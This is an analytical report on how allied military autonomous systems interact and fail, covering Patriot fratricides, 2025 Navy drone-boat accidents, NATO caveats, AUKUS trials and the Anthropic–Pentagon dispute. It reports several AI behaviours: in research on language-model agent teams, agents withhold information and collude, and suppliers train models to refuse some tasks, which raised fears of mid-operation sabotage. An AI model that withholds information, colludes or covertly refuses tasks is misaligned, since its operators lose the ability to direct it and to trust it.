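On paper, the American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all the coalition's air defences, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry. Patriot crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

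Early on 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator at about 18,000 feet.

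The IFF check failed partly because of a fault in the Tornado. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry thought a power supply had probably failed later without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, because a complete power failure in the aircraft might have disabled Mode 1 too. The inquiry said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

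The missing codes may have resulted from the battery's isolation. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought that seeing it would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft. A coalition officer had tactical control of air defence, but the battery had only a weak connection to him.

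Training made a mistake more likely because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The planners of the Tornado's return route had also not allowed for where the batteries were.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF equipment and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and this wider explanation is more useful for preventing another accident because a coalition must expect some aircraft to have broken equipment.

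### The F/A-18 and a precaution that backfired

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to allow a second look. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s.

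On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Two accounts differ on an important point.

In Central Command's account, a battery mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command's summary did not explain how the batteries and the centre mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

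Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to an F/A-18.

In Central Command's account, people ordered an attack based on a false picture, while in Hawley's, nobody intended to fire at that moment. Hawley's account explains more, including how a fast "missile" appeared where a jet was flying. But he had warned the Army about automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he has a stake in the explanation. In both accounts, the people involved had far less independent confirmation than they thought.

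Hawley's account also shows how a safety measure can cause an interaction failure. Putting launchers on standby and using automatic mode against fast missiles were each reasonable, but together they gave the command "ready" an effect that the officer either did not know about or forgot under pressure.

### Why rare errors became likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed these incidents and judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. It also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked a common picture of the air, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

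Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched only nine missiles that Patriot had to engage. If a classifier mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings over those sorties alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A test with nine missiles and a handful of aircraft would probably not expose the problem.

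The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews need better training, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a highly automated system. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Ding traces the shootdowns further back, to a development process in which Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, left most user feedback until the design was nearly finished. Because people already knew about many of these faults, he rejects the view that accidents in complex, fast-moving systems are unavoidable. His argument is persuasive for the identification problems, which exercises had exposed, but better software development would not have supplied the battery's missing radios.

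### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

The US Navy had three notable failures with drone boats in 2025, all during tests or exercises. In May it launched 30 boats that used Anduril's Lattice software. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post hostile to Anduril, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and that personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. The idling left 30 obstacles in the water at once, although idling is often a sensible response to a fault.

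On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He declined medical attention after his rescue. The Navy command involved said its preliminary investigation had found an "inadvertent command", but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

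Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives a fuller explanation. BlackSea built the boat and L3Harris supplied its autonomy software. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

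Once autonomous mode was on, the software required the drone boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. That rule makes sense for a boat moving freely, but a drone under tow cannot move away from the towboat, so it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone, and another captain had to put his boat between the two. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

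In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) said the collision was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

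One unnamed person told Reuters that both the June and July accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment. The later findings about the June accident support the claim of human error. The Navy appears not to have published a comparable finding for July, so it remains unclear why the moving boat failed to avoid a stationary one. The Pentagon nevertheless paused an L3Harris autonomy contract worth almost $20 million after the July collision, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

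These accidents show that crews needed a reliable way to see what mode a boat was in and to stop it, whoever had made it. They cannot be used to estimate how often mixed fleets fail, because the boats' trouble-free operating hours are not public.

### Research on interacting AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should be independent may collude. The first is the most relevant to the invented task force because its machines all serve one commander.

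In one demonstration, language models acted as drivers who needed to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models trained on different driving conventions failed to clear the road far more often than models without that training. Drones that give way according to different national rules could have the same problem, even if each rule works well among that nation's own drones. The experiment does not show how often drones would fail, because it used language models in a simple scenario without real sensors, jamming or physical movement.

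In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined records of teams of language-model agents working on tasks such as programming. They identified 14 types of failure, including agents withholding useful information and ignoring what other agents had told them. Military machines that exchange fixed message fields should avoid some of these problems. But a coalition may combine machines whose makers have never met, whereas the agents in each of these teams were set up to work together from the start.

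### What the remedies cost

Joint testing addresses all four failures, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten types of machine form 45 pairs. With two software versions of each type in service, there are 20 variants and 190 pairs, not counting groups of three. Shield AI expects the Air Force to update software overnight, which would leave little time to repeat even the most important tests.

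Rare faults are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent encounters without seeing it. They will have to run most of these in simulation and use live exercises to check whether the simulation is realistic. Live tests can mislead too. According to a government audit that Ding cites, threats in trials of the Aegis system came only from a predictable area, and crews could work out roughly when to expect them.

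Tests also do no good if nobody fixes the faults they reveal. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot system to miss an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Ding writes that specialists knew about the error and had developed a patch, but had not made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A coalition should therefore name someone who can keep a machine with a serious fault out of the force until its owner fixes it.

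Under version control, the orchestration software would check each machine's software, orders and identification codes before giving it a task. This would catch missing codes, like those in the Patriot battery, but not a part that fails later in flight. To catch such failures, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. However, strict version control lets one slow owner hold up the whole force. If Britain needs a week to approve an update, the commander must delay the update for everyone, leave munition B behind or accept a mismatch. A mismatch may be acceptable if the update only adds a new map display, but not if it changes what counts as a target.

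A shared stop command would let anyone with the right authority halt any machine, whoever made it, and would have helped the towboat captain in June. But an enemy who learned to forge the command could halt the whole force, so the command needs strong authentication, which makes it slower to use in an emergency. "Stop" also has to mean something different for each machine. A fixed-wing drone has to circle or land. A boat can idle, though the July collision shows that this isn't always safe.

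Stopping a defensive weapon can also leave forces exposed to the attacks it was meant to stop. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley writes that this effectively removed them from the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

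Separating machines in space or time is the simplest remedy, and it works even if their software is incompatible. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and a commander could likewise keep drone A and munition B in different areas. But an enemy can learn where the corridors are, and machines that never share an area can't support each other. Separation makes the most sense for new combinations of machines, and the commander can relax it as joint tests succeed.

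### Do mixed suppliers make a force safer?

Using several suppliers creates more interfaces that can fail, but it can also prevent one defect from disabling the whole force. All 30 boats in the May exercise used the same company's autonomy software. If half had used a competitor's, those 15 might have kept working and helped tow the others.

Suppose each supplier's software has a 5 per cent chance of a disabling defect on a given day. A force with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. If two suppliers each equip half the force and their defects are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing exactly half is 9.5 per cent. The average loss is the same. A commander who can finish the mission with half the force should prefer two suppliers, but a commander who needs every machine should prefer one.

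Using different suppliers can also help catch mistakes in identification. The two batteries' matching reports about the F/A-18 were persuasive but weak evidence, because both batteries used the same kind of equipment and software. If two unrelated models identify a vessel differently, the commander has a reason to look again. Checking again takes time, and some disagreements will be false alarms, so this method suits a slow search better than a missile attack.

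The benefit depends on how independent the suppliers are. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Military image-recognition models may behave differently, but models trained on similar pictures of ships could easily make the same mistakes. Buyers should test for shared errors instead of relying on the number of suppliers.

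The invented task force gets little of this protection because its machines share their recognition model and orchestration software. Replacing boat C's recognition model with an independently developed one would give the commander a useful check on the other machines' identifications, if the owners could afford to test the new combination. The task force would also need a simple backup for the orchestration software, such as radio contact with each machine's own operators, so that the commander could still reach the machines if the software failed.

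## How do allies share authority over autonomous systems?

Even when allied systems work together perfectly, the countries that own them may restrict how a commander uses them. In the hypothetical task force, Britain could forbid the use of its loitering munition against boats, and Australia could keep its uncrewed boat out of certain waters. NATO has long experience with such limits, though mostly on human units.

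### How a nation hands over a force

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), nations continue to own their forces and transfer authority over them conditionally. Each nation can restrict where, when and for what purpose a NATO commander may use its forces. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Nations offer forces for the operation. A country outside NATO, such as Australia, can take part only if the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, authorises it.
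2. A NATO command or the contributing nation certifies each force. It checks matters such as training, equipment and communications, and records any caveats.
3. Once the operation plan has approval, the Council issues an execution directive, and NATO's operational headquarters issues an activation order.
4. Each nation transfers authority to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands NATO operations. It may do this where the force embarks, in an assembly area or on arrival in the area of operations.
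5. The Supreme Commander delegates authority to the officer who will use the force, but cannot delegate more than the nation gave.

The nation that lends a unit keeps full command of it throughout. Under the doctrine, a commander with operational control must keep the unit's structure intact "unless otherwise agreed upon", which makes operational control slightly more flexible than its definition suggests. A country that lends forty small drones could therefore agree beforehand that the commander may split them up.

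Certification is the natural time to deal with software, but NATO's list of things to check has no separate entry for it. Certifiers could record which software version each machine runs, who may update it, and whether an ally's orchestration software may assign tasks to that machine. They would have to repeat some of this work whenever an owner updated a machine.

### The officer with the red card

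In Afghanistan, each national contingent in the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force had an officer who held its "red card". This officer could tell the allied commander that the country would not take part in an operation. Sometimes the officer could decide alone, but often had to call home first.

In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald (2012) studied these limits from 2003 to 2009, using about 85 interviews with senior officers and officials. NATO commanders faced 50 to 80 known caveats, plus an unknown number of informal ones.

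Some caveats limited where troops could operate. German troops mostly had to stay in the north, which was fairly peaceful for much of the period. German mentors there trained Afghan battalions and helped them get artillery and air support. When one of those battalions moved south or east, its mentors stayed behind, so it lost their help when it was likely to need it most.

Other caveats caused delays. In early 2004 Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian, led the NATO effort in Kabul. He needed permission from Ottawa before he could commit Canadian troops to riskier operations, and an answer could take 24 hours or more. A few times he had to look for other troops while he waited. After a large prison break in 2008, French mentors and their Afghan battalion arrived about a day late because they needed permission from Paris, according to several Canadian officers.

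Canada loosened its limits after General Rick Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces in 2005. Hillier, who had once needed a Canadian colonel's agreement to use Canadian troops in Afghanistan, let commanders in the field act first and explain later. Brigadier General David Fraser, who led the Canadians there in 2006, described his dealings with headquarters as "notification, not approval".

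Saideman and Auerswald argue that caveats come mainly from domestic politics. Parties in a coalition government must compromise over a deployment, and the less enthusiastic ones demand conditions. Seven of the eight large contributors with coalition governments had significant caveats. Where a president or a single-party government decided, the limits depended more on the past experience of the people in charge. Saideman and Auerswald rate British and American caveats as loose and Australian ones as medium. If their explanation is right, better software won't eliminate caveats.

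The interviews are good evidence that caveats delayed operations and frustrated commanders, but weaker evidence of how much harm this did. More than half of the interviewees were Canadian, American or British, and by 2009 those countries had loose limits on their own troops and often complained about other allies' limits. German officials said that NATO commanders had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid, while allied officers disagreed. Commanders who expected a refusal may also have stopped asking.

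The same problem arose in the 2011 campaign in Libya, to which Auerswald and Saideman extend their argument in *NATO in Afghanistan*. NATO commanded the air strikes, but only aircraft from countries that had agreed to strike carried them out.

### Writing a caveat that software can apply

A red-card officer can review a few operations a day. Suppose the orchestration software in the hypothetical task force proposes forty tasks an hour for British machines, and the British officer needs two minutes to check each one. Reviewing one hour's tasks would take 80 minutes. Britain would have to turn most of its limits into constraints that the software applies before it assigns a task, and leave only the difficult cases to the officer.

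Some limits are easy to convert, such as a ban on leaving a region, which becomes a boundary on a map. Germany's rule on lethal force in Afghanistan would have been much harder to convert, because it allowed such force only if an attack was taking place or "imminent". If a fast boat is three kilometres from the invented task force and approaching at 30 knots, it will arrive in a little over three minutes. Munition B is allowed to attack it if Britain's programmers define "imminent" as within five minutes, but not if they define it as within one minute.

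Soldiers have to make the same judgement, but they can also consider whether the boat has slowed down or its crew is waving. The programmer who chooses the number is in effect setting policy on the use of force, so ministers, or someone they have authorised, should approve the number.

The circumstances that led a government to set a limit can change too. In 2009 insurgents moved into northern Afghanistan, and attacks on German forces increased sharply. Germany's defence minister removed restrictions on some offensive operations, but members of the parliament's defence committee apparently learned of this only in July. Software would have kept applying the old restrictions until someone changed them in every machine. This could leave a force bound by a rule that its government had abandoned, but it could also protect a parliament from quiet changes by a minister if its members could inspect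 the settings.

Secret limits cause a different problem because orchestration software cannot plan around a limit that nobody has entered. More than one senior commander told Saideman and Auerswald that unstated caveats were "insidious". Some units also avoided certain operations on their own initiative because they feared a political backlash at home. Britain could hide its limit inside munition B's own mission autonomy, which would reject forbidden tasks without giving a reason. But the commander would then discover the limit during the operation, perhaps after drone A had already left to scout, and an ally could infer the limit by recording the refusals. Britain would do better to list the tasks for which the munition is unavailable and keep only its reasons secret.

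Finally, someone has to be able to lift a limit in time, since an answer from London that takes a day is useless if the minelayer will finish in an hour. Britain could give its officer a digital credential that lifts certain limits for one mission and then expires, and let only ministers lift others. The credential would resemble Britain's key to a Thor missile, except that it could cover a type of task instead of a single launch. If jamming stops the officer's permission from reaching the munition, the limit should stay in force. Britain would lose some chances to attack, but if the limit lapsed whenever the link failed, an enemy could remove it by jamming.

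### Two cheap limits can be expensive together

The hypothetical task force had three jobs in the strait, and its best plan took 16 minutes of total working time. The table shows how that total changes when owners bar their machines from the strike.

| Who bars its machine from the strike | Best remaining plan | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A scouts, B strikes, C relays | 16 |
| United States only | A scouts, B strikes, C relays | 16 |
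| Britain only | A strikes, B scouts, C relays | 19 |
| Britain and the United States | A scouts, B relays, C strikes | 31 |
| All three countries | None | – |

The American limit alone causes no delay, because drone A was not going to strike anyway. The British limit alone adds three minutes. Together they add 15, because drone A and munition B can each replace the other in the strike. When neither is available, boat C has to carry out the strike, which takes it 15 minutes, and a slower machine has to take over the boat's relay job.

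It is unclear which government is responsible for the delay, because the answer depends on which limit came first. If the American limit came first, the British one appears to add all 15 minutes. If the British limit came first, it added only 3 and the American one added 12. Averaging the two orders assigns 9 minutes to Britain and 6 to the United States. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and it could give allies a neutral starting point for arguing about whose limits cause the most delay.

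In practice, the commander needs to know which country to ask for an exception. With both limits in force, an exception from Britain would save 15 minutes and one from the United States would save 12. A larger force would need software to find the best request. With 60 caveats, there are 60 single exceptions and 1,770 pairs to consider. A computer that tests ten options a second could check them all in about three minutes, well before an operation starts.

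These totals measure only time. Britain may have good reasons for its limit, such as doubts about how well munition B recognises small boats, in which case the slower plan may be better.

### What the AUKUS trials have shown

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have tested shared autonomy through Pillar II of AUKUS, their defence partnership. Pillar II covers military technology that includes AI and autonomous systems.

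The first AI trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon airfield in England. The partners exchanged AI models, used them on one another's drones and retrained them while the drones were flying, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). Retraining means adjusting a model's internal values using new examples, such as images of an unfamiliar vehicle. The partners wanted to improve the models' performance against known targets and let them identify new ones, Forces News reported.

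These drones were on a reconnaissance mission, so a mistake by a retrained model would have produced a bad report, not an attack. Retraining the model on an armed drone in flight would be harder to justify, because a model that learns to recognise a new vehicle may become worse at recognising one it was trained on earlier, and there would be little time to test for this.

Later that year, the partners tested whether robotic ground vehicles in South Australia could finish their missions and stay connected in a contested environment, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

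In 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States each flew several drones in the same airspace during Project Convergence, an American-led exercise. A joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the aircraft, where it helped a human operator find and attack ground targets, according to the British government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The strikes were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). British officials described the exchange of "data and control" between the three countries' technologies as seamless. But neither government's announcement included figures for recognition errors or failed handovers, so it is hard to know what the officials meant by "seamless".

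The partners then controlled one another's machines over long distances. In October 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence, personnel in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while personnel at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. During Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, people in Australia operated a large underwater vehicle in Britain. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) presents this as proof that the partners can "assume command" of each other's assets, although in the usual military sense it was proof of control rather than command.

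Another part of Talisman Sabre more closely resembled the invented task force. One military headquarters directed personnel from the three countries as they used autonomous air, land and sea machines for reconnaissance and simulated strikes against a mock amphibious landing. The Australian Department of Defence does not describe what happened if a country objected to a task, which a coalition commander would find most useful to know.

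The newest results come from a test on 13 September 2026, when the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an inert torpedo, developed jointly by the United States and Australia, at a test range in Scotland. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that the test concentrated on the interface between the weapon and the vehicle. The test therefore answered a technical question about carrying an ally's weapon but did not settle who would authorise a live shot.

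In October the three AUKUS countries tested more than 40 technologies off southern California in an exercise called Maritime Big Play Pacific. Britain sent thirteen uncrewed surface vessels and four underwater gliders. Captain Keith Taylor of the Royal Navy said in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* that the partners were developing common control software to let different machines "operate and fight as one". The US Navy did not identify the technologies or say how many vessels took part, and its announcement gave no date for publishing results, according to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*.

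The partners' plans for 2026 also included a common baseline for autonomy and a shared environment for simulated tests. Both would help with problems between separately built machines, since the partners could try new software combinations without bringing every machine to the same place. In December, *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, credited Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation but judged that its success would depend on whether it delivers. That seems fair, because although the trials have become larger and more realistic since 2023, a trial with prepared crews doesn't establish that the same arrangement would work in a war.

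### Sharing data, control and decisions about force

Announcements about allies' autonomous systems often use "sharing" to mean different things. A government can give an ally data, control of a machine, or consent to the ally's decision to use force.

| What one state gives another | Example | What the owner can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A shared command hub at a British army experiment in March 2026 | What to share and on what terms |
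| Control | The vehicle in Britain that people in Australia operated in 2025 | Which missions to allow and when to take control back |
| Consent to a decision to use force | Britain lets the invented task force's commander choose targets for munition B | Limits set beforehand, and a recall if there is still time |

A state can give any of these without the others. Australia could let an American operator steer boat C but require an Australian officer to approve each attack. Or British personnel could keep full control of munition B but launch it at a target that the American commander chose. Britain would then rely on an ally's judgement about whom to attack.

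Data sharing is the easiest arrangement to agree to, but shared data can still contribute to an attack, as the tracking data from Southern Command's partners may. A transfer document should therefore cover the use of data as well as machines. For example, Australia could let the hypothetical task force use boat C's reports for navigation and defence but require Australian consent before anyone uses them to select a target.

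The AUKUS trials have publicly demonstrated shared data and control. Outsiders can learn much less from them about consent to the use of force, because the strikes in the 2024 and 2025 trials were simulated and the torpedo was inert. A government can let an ally direct a simulated attack without deciding whether it would let that ally direct a real one.

### NATO's Maven and its AI principles

NATO's best-known shared AI system, Maven Smart System, mainly handles data and uses software from the American company Palantir. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after defining what it needed, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026). NATO introduced the system in an exercise that May and declared it fully capable in technical terms on 22 June 2026. It also approved Maven for its classified network, so commanders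 can use it in real missions. In July, RBC-Ukraine's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* reported that the alliance was adopting it to monitor Russian troop movements.

Maven combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors, and can run AI models from several suppliers, including Mistral of France and Meta of the United States. It gives a NATO commander better information but no new authority over national forces. If Maven shows a British munition close to a target, the commander can use that munition only under the terms on which Britain transferred it.

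Members also differ on whether to use Maven in their own forces. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Germany and France have declined because they worry about depending on an American supplier, according to *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Palantir denies that it or the American government could switch the system off remotely, but Exame points out that this is the company's own assurance, not an independent finding.

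NATO's rules for using AI are six broad principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Its members agreed on them in 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not settle which country may deactivate a machine that one ally owns and another is directing, so the allies still have to write that into the transfer document.

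European exercises have also tested arrangements for shared control. At the REPMUS exercise in Portugal in 2025, personnel tried several ways of commanding and controlling uncrewed systems. The Royal Navy described these as building blocks for later operations but did not specify who would command the machines in those operations.

### Data, models and test results that allies keep to themselves

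Many allies will share a finished report more willingly than the data behind it. A report of a minelayer's position reveals little about the sensor that found it, but the original recording may reveal the sensor's range, weaknesses and location. Some governments also want to keep suppliers away from their data. The Vanguard USA quoted the German vice admiral Thomas Daum as saying that giving industry personnel access to national datasets was "out of the question".

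Recognition models perform worse when allies keep their data separate. A model trained only on American recordings may do badly in the Baltic or off northern Australia. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the Pentagon's Kimberly Sablon said after the 2024 trial that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI solely on American operational data.

Countries can share a trained model without handing over the recordings behind it, though an expert can sometimes recover information about the recordings from the model. Sharing is also hard to undo. If Britain left the invented task force and took back its recordings, they would still influence any model already trained on them. The only sure way to remove that influence would be to retrain the model without the British data. The three governments should therefore agree before training starts on who may keep using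 the model if one of them leaves.

Test results are just as important to a commander, but a single average can mislead. Suppose Britain tests the invented task force's recognition model and reports that it correctly identifies 95 per cent of minelayers. The model was right 98 per cent of the time in the five sixths of test images taken level with the vessel, but only 80 per cent of the time in the rest, which were taken from overhead. The average is accurate, but drone A views vessels from overhead, so it would miss one minelayer in five.

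The commander needs the detailed results, but an enemy could learn from them which view of a vessel the model handles badly, so Britain may not want to give them to every officer in a coalition. It could instead test the model under the conditions the commander expects and share only those results. Or it could let a few cleared specialists from each country see all the results and advise the commander on which machine to trust.

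## Can a software supplier limit what a commander does?

Companies, like countries, can restrict a commander. In the hypothetical task force, one company supplies the orchestration software and another supplies the image-recognition model, and neither takes orders from the American commander. How much they can limit the commander depends largely on whether they can act during an operation or only while negotiating a contract.

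### Seven means of influence

| Means | What the supplier can do | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Forbid certain uses | Agreed at purchase; they bind users during an operation but do not physically stop them |
| Behaviour built into a model | Train the model to refuse some tasks | Set before delivery; still works during an operation |
| Remote access | Close an account or cut off a service | At once, if the software needs the supplier's servers or network |
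| Updates | Change how the software behaves, or withhold a repair | During an operation, if machines accept updates in the field |
| Maintenance | Withdraw engineers or parts | Usually over days or months |
| Data rights | Withhold the code, training data or technical documents that another firm would need | Settled at purchase; felt when something needs changing |
| Refusal to renew | Stop selling | When the contract ends |

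Suppose the image-recognition company objects to attacks on small boats. If its licence forbids such attacks, all three machines in the invented task force can still carry them out, and the company can only complain, sue or end the contract afterwards. If the company trained the model not to classify small boats as targets, the machines will not target them, even when every link to the company is down. The company could switch the model off at once only if the model ran on the company's servers, which would be a poor design for weapons that have to work through jamming.

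A government's data rights determine how hard it is to get around a supplier's other limits. A government that has the code, the training data and permission to change them can hire another firm to retrain the model. Otherwise it has to go back to the original supplier or start again with a different model.

A supplier's limit, like a national caveat, does less harm if it is stated in advance than if it first appears during an operation. A limit may appear that late because the supplier has changed something or because nobody had found out what the model would refuse to do.

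### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, drawing on both sides' emails, memos and sworn statements. Military users reached a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

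In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

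The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

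On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

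Michael set out the security case in a memo on 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

The military was already relying on Claude, mainly through Palantir's Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The newspaper credited Claude with enabling American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of a campaign. That is a strong claim about one component of a targeting system, but it helps explain why the Pentagon worried about losing the software.

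### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, and that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

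The technical evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted much of Michael's memo. After Anthropic handed a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see users' prompts. A deployed model did not change by itself, and replacing it meant delivering a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers tested before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

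The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said AI models were so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon could not evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). If that is true, it calls for caution with every company's models and does not explain why Anthropic's were worse.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the case under section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic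 does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

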